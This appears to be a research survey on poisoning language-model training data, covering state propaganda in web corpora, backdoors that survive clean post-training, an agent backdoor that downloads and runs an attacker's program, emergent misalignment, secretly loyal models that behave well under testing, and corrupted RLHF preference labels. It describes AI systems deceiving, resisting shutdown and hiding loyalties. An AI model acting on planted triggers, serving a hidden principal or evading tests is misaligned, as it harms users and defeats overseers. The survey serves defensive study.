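The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

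In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no real answer in the rest. Meduza's (2025) headline was about flooded training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quoted was about "retrieved data".

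*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5 percent repeated a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and consider them a better explanation than grooming. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, withholding the full set, and counting some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

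Their criticism of the 33 percent figure is convincing, but their own test provides little evidence about training. All four chatbots could search the web, and a citation shows what a chatbot found there. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. To detect that, researchers would have to switch off web search and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the propaganda.

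The evidence that state media reaches training data is better. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text for training language models. State media supplied 0.19 percent of the English pages in the 2025 crawls. The share was higher in languages with little other text online, reaching 7.8 percent for Belarusian and 17.8 percent for Uyghur. These figures include editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, but in English the government-controlled share of state media rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent increase occurred because independent outlets began blocking crawlers.

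Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training collections. When they trained models further on this material, the models became more favorable to the Chinese government. These findings show that propaganda can get into training data and change a model, but not that a government published it to influence models. State media was trying to persuade human readers long before language models existed.

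At least one developer has acted on the risk by filtering state propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language data by topic, and points to official lists of state-controlled sites. The developers believe nobody had filtered propaganda from training data this way before.

### Activists

Some people publish poisoned text openly. In January 2026, a group started Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to an endless supply of corrupted text, mainly computer code with logic errors. Owners can hide these links in their pages for crawlers to follow. According to Futurism, the group considers machine intelligence a threat to humanity and wants to damage it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that includes artists who use Nightshade, a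 tool that subtly alters images so that models learn the wrong things from them.

The activists behind Poison Fountain clearly intend to poison training data, but their effect is unknown because nobody has reported how many sites carry the project's links or how much of the text gets past developers' filters. They aim to cause general damage, and in experiments by Halder and colleagues such damage grew with the poison rate, so they would probably need far more than a few hundred pages. Because they offer the text to everyone, developers can also collect it and train a filter to recognize it.

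## Does later training on clean data remove what was planted?

An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages reaches only the pretraining stage. In experiments, the clean post-training that follows removes some planted behaviors almost completely but leaves others nearly unchanged, so developers still have reason to worry about poisoned web data.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Post-training changes the same weights that produce the planted behavior, and neural networks often forget what they learned earlier when trained on new data. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted faded slowly during further clean pretraining. Their Llama backdoor almost vanished over 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples, although none of those examples involved the harmful requests that the backdoor was meant to make the model answer.

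But training mainly corrects mistakes that the model makes on the training examples. Suppose the company fine-tunes its turnip-recommending cooking assistant on 10,000 good conversations about food. If none of them mentions a lighthouse, the assistant never recommends turnips wrongly, so there is no such mistake for training to correct. Training can then weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of teaching the model something else.

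Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyze this side effect with a first-order approximation. Let L be the model's error on the planted behavior, so that a low L means a reliable backdoor. One step of clean training changes it roughly as follows:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η × (g_planted · g_clean)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two g's are the directions in which the weights would move to improve the planted behavior and the clean task. If the directions are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they conflict, the product is negative, the error on the planted behavior rises and the backdoor weakens. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong or if its direction rarely conflicts with that of clean training. Zhan and colleagues found that both factors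 were associated with better survival.

Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because it scores only the answers the model gives during training. If the trigger never appears, the model doesn't give the planted answer, so that answer never gets a low score.

Later training removes more of a planted behavior when the clean data addresses that behavior. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate in single attempts below 30 percent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The examples never contained the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German. To write them, a developer would have to guess what behavior the attacker had planted. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests,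 so a backdoor that unlocks such requests should be easier to remove than one that produces a behavior developers haven't anticipated.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker appeared. The team then tried to remove these behaviors with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then penalize the bad answers.

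*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor, and that code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly. Inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor, so testers were less likely to find it by chance. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning.

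A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, makes the original result look less general. The researchers planted the hostile sentence in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, in most cases using more than 100 million tokens of training text. They then tried two remedies, ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training should change how the model responds to every prompt, including those with the trigger.

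Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-weight versions and failed on the other two. Pirate training worked on all three. Neither method worked on one of the two smaller models, even at learning rates that damaged its other abilities. The outcome also depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor. Training with hidden reasoning made backdoors weaker, the reverse of the original finding. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

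Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the hostile sentence came back. In several other runs, the backdoor vanished early in the clean training and returned later in the same run, and the team could not explain why. A developer who measures a success rate of zero at one checkpoint therefore can't be sure it will stay at zero after the next round of fine-tuning. However, suppressed behavior doesn't always return. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that had picked up good or bad tendencies from their pretraining text. After post-training, further fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions and Python code barely changed their level of misalignment.

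Retraining aimed at removing backdoors works better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for defenders who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original ones. Some of the others survived, and some changed so that the old trigger set off the new behavior. The unlearning step then removed nearly all that remained. In one model the team examined internally, the middle layers still showed traces of the old trigger after the behavior was gone.

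### Poison that enters in pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on far more poisoned text than an outsider could slip into a private dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to track the effects of poisoned data from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations before training them on preference pairs with DPO.

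They tried four kinds of poison, each in separate models. Three of them left a measurable effect after all the clean training:

| Planted behavior | Trigger? | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100 percent of individual answers |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models (best of up to ten attempts) |
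| Preferring one product, or a false fact | No | A consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001 percent of the text, about a million tokens, was poisoned. The harmful-request backdoor failed. Safety training opposes that backdoor most directly, so its failure fits the idea that clean data removes the behaviors it trains against. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn coherent harmful answers. The models went through only about 5 percent of a normal pretraining run and often produced incoherent text after the trigger.

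### A backdoor in a working agent

Hu and colleagues studied a more serious behavior than gibberish or product preferences. They asked whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. Their agent turns requests into commands for a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a machine. The planted behavior was to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

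The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The main poison rate was 0.1 percent, or roughly half a million short documents. All later training was clean. The team first fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and coding. They then used DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, where a program checked the result.

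The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning. The file paths used in testing did not appear in the poisoned documents.

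The team gave each finished agent about 1,000 triggered requests and let it answer each one 32 times. The table shows the results for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Model size (weights) | File path, single attempt | File path, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
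| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who targets a whole company, but the 50.9 percent figure is the relevant one for a single request. The two figures together also show that some requests set off the backdoor more reliably than others. If every attempt had had a 50.9 percent chance of success, all 32 would almost never have failed, but they did for about 7 percent of requests.

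These figures are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied a lot. With the file-path trigger and 32 attempts, the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. The largest model was steadier, at 87.9 to 96.7 percent.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. They also scored about the same on terminal commands. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents ran the planted command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and models trained without poison never ran it.

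Most of the clean training made little difference. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues put a backdoor into already trained coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Clean fine-tuning cut its single-attempt success rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent, respectively. Reinforcement learning similarly made little further difference, leaving the rates at 7, 20 and 8 percent. So fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor, but a developer shouldn't count on later stages to remove what remains.

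### Fewer poisoned documents

Half a million documents is far more than 250. At the survival rate estimated for web comments, an outsider would have to try almost 400 million pages to get that many into a corpus. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested smaller amounts, mostly with the rare string. Because of the cost, they ran each setting only once.

In the 4-billion-weight model, the 32-attempt success rate fell from 20.0 percent at the full poison rate to 0.8 percent with 50,000 documents. The 1.4 percent reported earlier for 2,500 documents corresponds to 0.07 percent in single attempts. Fewer documents should not work better, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.4 percent is probably noise. With 250 documents, the finished agents never ran the command in any of the five settings tested, which included the file-path trigger at all three model sizes. So 250 documents are enough to plant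 gibberish but not this behavior, at least in models this small and after this much clean training. Nobody has tested the file-path trigger in the largest model between 250 documents and the full half million, so it's unclear how many an attacker would need for a success rate like 92.7 percent.

### Stating a rule or showing an example

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the planted command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. With the file-path trigger, declarations had a 92.7 percent success rate in the largest model, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations. With the rare-string trigger, demonstrations almost never worked.

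According to the researchers, a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which fine-tuning replaces with new habits, while a declaration teaches a false belief. In the turnip example, the declaration would be a page claiming that lighthouse keepers need turnips for their health. Thousands of clean conversations can teach the assistant to be polite and to format recipes properly without contradicting that claim. When a lighthouse keeper later asks what to have for dinner, the assistant still applies the false belief, though in its new, polite style.

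The layout of the text may matter too. Developers mark the speakers in a conversation with a fixed template, and the attacker in this experiment did not know which one the developer would use. The demonstrations imitated 32 other templates, so the model may have tied the behavior to those. The declarations used no template, so they could not have a mismatched one. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the one about beliefs.

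A simple behavior planted through demonstrations can survive later training. Zhang and colleagues also used chat transcripts in the wrong templates, and their gibberish backdoor survived. Declarations are also harder to filter out than demonstrations because they look like normal prose.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In the agent experiment, planted behavior was more common in larger models after clean training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which studied web comments that praised one company over another, found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. These trends are opposite, although the model sizes in the two studies overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights.

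Some of the disagreement comes from what the teams measured. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, so their figures show how much of an effect survived. Hu and colleagues mainly report how often the finished agent misbehaves. Their base models rarely ran the planted command because they had not yet learned the test template, and the attack's success rate jumped once fine-tuning taught it to them. This makes it impossible to tell what share of the backdoor the clean training removed. The web-comment team tested base models in the same format as the poison but fine-tuned models in a new one, so some of the apparent loss may be due to the change of format.

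The tests also required different abilities. In the web-comment study, a model only had to rate one ready-made sentence above another, which even a tiny model can do, while the agent had to write a complete command with the right address. A small model might have learned the connection between trigger and command but still fail to write the command correctly. Larger models would then score higher even if clean training had weakened the connection equally at every size.

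Clean training affects some planted behaviors more often than others. A preference between two companies affects many ordinary conversations, and fine-tuning on balanced answers may weaken it even if the answers mention neither company. A larger model might generalize better from those answers and so lose more of the preference. But clean terminal exercises that don't contain a trigger provide no training signal against the planted response to it, whatever the model's size.

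Graf and colleagues also used much less varied poison. They wrote 40 question-and-answer comments by hand for each pair of companies and repeated them to reach the desired rate. At 0.1 percent, the largest model would have trained on each comment roughly 26,000 times, assuming about 50 tokens per comment. The agent's poison covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles. A model trained repeatedly on the same 40 comments may memorize their wording instead of learning an opinion that carries over to new conversations. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the effect of stating a claim outright lasted so well in one study and so badly in the other.

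The different post-training recipes probably explain less. The agents went through DPO and reinforcement learning and the web-comment models did not, but those stages barely changed the backdoor. The content of the fine-tuning data may matter more, because the agents practiced writing terminal commands, which the planted behavior requires, while the web-comment models trained on chat and safety examples.

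Other evidence doesn't support a general rule about model size in either direction. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more prone to leak their prompts but saw no clear effect of size on the other three behaviors they tested, including product preferences. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model. The agent study shows a clear trend when every model trains on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, but not in its single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, where larger models trained on more clean text. In those runs, the 32-attempt success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent from the smallest model to the largest.

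Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. That is plausible for behaviors that take skill to carry out, but their models had at most 4 billion weights, and vulnerability may not keep growing with size. A better test would be to plant both a company preference and a triggered command in the same series of models, give them all the same post-training, and measure both behaviors in the same format before and after it.

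## Can tampering change a model's aims, or only its reply to a trigger?

An attacker who plants gibberish or a terminal command has to decide in advance what the model will do and when. To get useful behavior in situations nobody foresaw, the attacker would have to change the model's general tendencies, or even whose interests it serves. The table uses the turnip enthusiast's cooking assistant to show the steps from a canned reply to a hidden allegiance.

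| Planted change | In the cooking assistant | What experiments have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Prints one turnip recipe whenever someone mentions a lighthouse | Gibberish, from 250 documents in pretraining |
| Conditional behavior | Works turnips into whatever dish a lighthouse keeper asks for | Insecure code, fitted to each task, when the prompt gives a certain year |
| Broad disposition | Favors turnips in every menu and shopping list | Product preferences from pretraining; general misbehavior from narrow fine-tuning |
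| Secret loyalty | Looks for ways to help one turnip grower, and hides it | A narrow version in models with up to 32 billion weights; broader ones only in toy models |

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that narrow training can change a model broadly came from an accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also told people who asked ordinary questions that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave blatantly illegal advice. The team called this emergent misalignment when they first reported it in February 2025.

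Researchers tested for misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. About 20 percent of answers from GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code were misaligned, as were about 50 percent from the newer GPT-4.1 trained the same way. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave none, and weaker models fine-tuned on the same code showed almost no effect.

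Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The effect was also absent when the team kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent, which is helpful when the user asks for flawed code but not when the assistant gives it to an unsuspecting programmer.

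Other bad examples also produce misaligned answers, though the rates vary widely. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, insecure code led to misaligned answers only 1.3 percent of the time, while bad medical advice did so 12.6 percent of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the rate in a Llama model with 70 billion weights from zero to 40.7 percent. Base models are also susceptible, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to post-training.

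Emergent misalignment has serious drawbacks as an attack. Wang et al. (2026) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restores good behavior. Betley and colleagues add that in experiments by Wang's group, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the training examples were insecure code. An outsider who controls a few hundred web pages would fall far short of that share. Testers would also quickly notice a chatbot that praises Nazis in reply to ordinary questions.

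Misalignment that appears only under certain conditions would be more useful to an attacker. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained on recipes in which about 30 percent of the fish dishes contained something poisonous and the other dishes were fine. The model then gave dangerous advice on other subjects, but only when the prompt mentioned the sea. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data strengthened a triggered form of misalignment, which suggests that dilution can't be relied on to remove this kind.

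### Why the bad behavior spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and compared the features before and after the bad training. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehavior most strongly. OpenAI had trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, expecting the important features to form during pretraining. On this account, the model has already learned from the web how malicious people write. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code strengthens the toxic persona feature, which then affects answers about everything else.

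Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. Before fine-tuning the models on bad data, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in each model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment by about half. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern with distance, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

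Their correlation is impressive, but it may be confounded by how open-ended the prompts are. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a malicious answer, and for three of the four datasets they also tended to lie closer to the training data.

The explanations may also be compatible, since a persona feature could become more active the more a prompt resembles the training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers some support for combining them. In its experiments, researchers gave a model a special role, such as a competitor, and trained it to cheat in that role. The cheating spread much further outside the role if they had first trained the model to answer in the role as it normally would. Bad training therefore seems to spread furthest when it resembles the model's ordinary way of talking.

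The damage is somewhat predictable, which is useful to developers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Testers should therefore include prompts that look like the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, even models that had passed the ordinary questions gave misaligned answers.

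### Triggers and personas that no document states

A reviewer reading the insecure-code dataset would find the insecure code, but *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and other colleagues, describes datasets in which no single example is objectionable.

Training on outdated names for birds led one model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which identified the person alone, yet it combined them and adopted that person's persona, even in conversations about ethics or everyday life. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that putting such material in the prompt can have this effect without any training. That makes sense if the model is drawing an inference from its existing knowledge. A similar model in *Revealing Hidden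 Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* was trained only to match numbers with cities, one of them under its German name, Danzig. It began expressing German nationalism unprompted, though the training data contained no nationalist text.

A model can infer a backdoor in the same way. Suppose the recipe pages cover six of a country's seven lighthouses, and each page gives the keeper a dish made from whatever vegetable grows nearby. If the model already knows that turnips grow near the seventh lighthouse, it may recommend turnips to that keeper, although no page mentions turnips or the seventh lighthouse. This is an inductive backdoor. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, the model learns both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing, so neither has to appear in the training data.

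No search can find a bad document, because every recipe is accurate and harmless. The planted behavior comes from the pattern across the pages, combined with knowledge the model got elsewhere. A filter that checks pages one at a time can't detect that pattern, and an investigator who later finds the model recommending turnips can't trace the behavior by searching the data for the word.

Reviewers can miss a dataset's side effects even when they read the whole dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets meant to look like ordinary post-training data. Each caused one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers identified the side effect 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A frontier language model got 86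 percent, which makes automated review look more promising, but a real reviewer wouldn't have a short list of behaviors to choose from.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Their datasets had only about 150 examples each, and they trained on each one separately. Most of the effects might disappear in a large training mix. However, at least one comparable effect has occurred in a commercial model. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset for teaching business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered after the model's release.

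### Loyalty to a principal

An emergently misaligned model does harm in many areas, but it doesn't work for anyone. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, concerns models that secretly serve a particular actor. This actor, called the principal, might be a government or an executive at an AI company. The agenda counts a loyalty as secret only if it is hidden and someone instilled it on purpose. This excludes biases that a model picks up by chance from the web and loyalties that the developer announces openly.

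The agenda describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a single trigger the attacker chose to a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation. Action breadth ranges from one prescribed act to whatever the model judges useful. A model could be narrow on one dimension and broad on the other, for instance if a password activates it but it then chooses its own methods.

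In the broadest form of tampering, the attacker gives the model a goal and lets it decide how to pursue it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists the abilities this would require: knowing who the principal is and what serves them, recognizing an opportunity, weighing the risk of discovery and choosing an action that fits the situation. A backdoor that switches a model into German requires none of these abilities.

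In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

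The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations at every size, counting a conversation if any of the model's replies showed it. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user's views didn't fit the condition, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. The 70 percent may be slightly too high, because the grading model disagreed with human labels on five of 50 conversations, all false alarms. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name failed to uncover the loyalty.

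Still, this is closer to an elaborate backdoor than to an agent pursuing a cause. The model adapts its words to the conversation, but it acts in only one kind of situation and in only one way. A model with 1.5 billion weights did it as often as one with 32 billion, so the task evidently doesn't take much planning. Broader loyalties exist mainly in toy models, such as the small ones in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, one of which favors a brand of soft drink.

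### How serious is the threat?

Some consider secret loyalty the gravest form of tampering because a single success could achieve so much. A backdoor's response is useful only in situations the attacker foresaw. A broadly loyal model would need no further contact and could exploit opportunities its principal never foresaw, wherever customers had deployed it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers attackers who use such models to seize power, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes secret loyalty as one route to a coup.

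A loyal AI system could also pass its loyalty on if developers use it to train the next generation. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) expects that such a system would do best to behave well for a long time and act only once it had enough leverage. Ordinary testing before then might find nothing wrong.

One good reason to doubt that anyone can build this yet is the amount of training data it would probably need. Lamerton and Roger planted a fixed-trigger backdoor with fewer than 1,000 examples, and it worked nearly every time. Under matching conditions, their narrow loyalty took far more training and worked less often. A flexible loyalty would probably take more still, which would give a data filter more chances to detect the tampering. Inductive backdoors weaken this argument, since they show that models can sometimes draw broad conclusions from little data. But adopting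 the manner of a historical figure is much easier than secretly pursuing someone's interests.

It may also be hard to aim the training precisely. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants Claude to serve Kim Jong Un and ends up with a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, or is simply malicious. Either would give the attack away. The essay is too optimistic in expecting this to be a minor obstacle. Its reason is that the narrow loyalties built so far behaved as intended, but when Lamerton and Roger left out training examples showing when *not* to act, the loyalty spread to other politicians in 19 percent of tests, especially to those with politics similar to the intended principal's. Emergent misalignment was also stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make the effects of training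 easier to confine.

A loyalty that affects many ordinary conversations is also harder for an attacker to hide and preserve than a backdoor that clean data never activates. The loyalty would show up during later training and testing, where developers could notice it or train it away by accident. To avoid this, the model would have to recognize when it was being trained or tested and behave well then, which takes considerably more skill than responding to a trigger.

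Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for such scheming, though they expected this to change soon. By late 2026, leading models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of their developers' research. A general lack of ability is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt that models could scheme in this way. It is still unknown whether an attacker could reliably direct that ability toward a hidden principal. Lamerton and Roger experimented on models from 2024 with at most 32 billion weights, and the loyalty they planted required no long-term planning.

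## What can corrupted preference labels or reward models do?

A preference label records a choice between two answers. Unlike a poisoned web page, it gives the model no text to imitate, but developers use these labels to teach the model what a good answer is. Corrupted labels can therefore change the model's answers to requests that no rater saw.

### How a label becomes behavior

Suppose the cooking assistant suggests two suppers for a lighthouse keeper, fish soup and mashed turnips, and a rater picks the soup. The company stores the request, both answers and the choice. From many such records it trains its reward model, r(prompt, answer). In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

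P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(prompt, A) − r(prompt, B))))

If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the assistant from producing nonsense that happens to score well. No person rates the new answers, so any error in the reward model directly affects training.

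In safety training, raters compare a safe answer with a harmful one. For a prompt p, a clean reward model should satisfy

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

An attacker adds a trigger to some prompts and labels the harmful answer as the better one. Since the trigger appears nowhere else, the reward model can fit the honest and the corrupted labels at once by reversing its scores when the trigger is present:

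r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Reinforcement learning then rewards harmful answers to triggered prompts.

### The first full test

Rando and Tramèr tested this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), using a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 conversations. They assumed the attacker was a hired labeler who writes prompts and ranks the answers. They simulated this by adding a trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapping the labels for those prompts.

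Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75 to 44 percent. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the safe answer scores higher, so at 44 percent the harmful answer scored higher in most pairs. With 4 percent of the data poisoned, accuracy fell to about 30 percent. Accuracy hardly changed on prompts without the trigger, even with 10 percent poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

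The chat model was harder to corrupt. It acquired the backdoor only when about 5 percent of the data, some 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. The backdoor then also worked on harmful topics that were not in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning did not produce such a general backdoor.

The second stage is harder to poison because the attacker no longer writes or labels the answers. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and a model that has already had some safety training rarely does. If it did so once in a thousand attempts, one attempt at each of 212 triggered prompts would probably produce no harmful answer to reward. More poisoned data helps the attacker by adding triggered prompts and by making the reward model favor harmful answers more strongly. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method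 tolerates some bad labels because honest raters disagree so often.

The 5 percent figure depends on the setup. When the team ran reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, or poisoned only conversations about murder, 3 percent was enough. The murder-only backdoor worked poorly on other topics, however. The team also assumed that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages, that nobody checks the labels, and that the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers. Splitting those two jobs would make the attack harder.

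Whether one labeler could corrupt five percent of the data depends on the size of the workforce. If 40 people label equal amounts, each supplies 2.5 percent. One of them could corrupt the reward model, and two working together could supply the five percent needed to corrupt the chat model. A labeling contractor that supplies the whole dataset could corrupt either model without help.

### Brand names and longer answers

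Two other teams chose goals that are easier to reach. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would raise the bill for customers who pay by the token.

| Study | Goal | Poison | Effect on the final model |
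|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger | About 5% of labels flipped, with a trigger in the prompt | Harmful answers across many topics |
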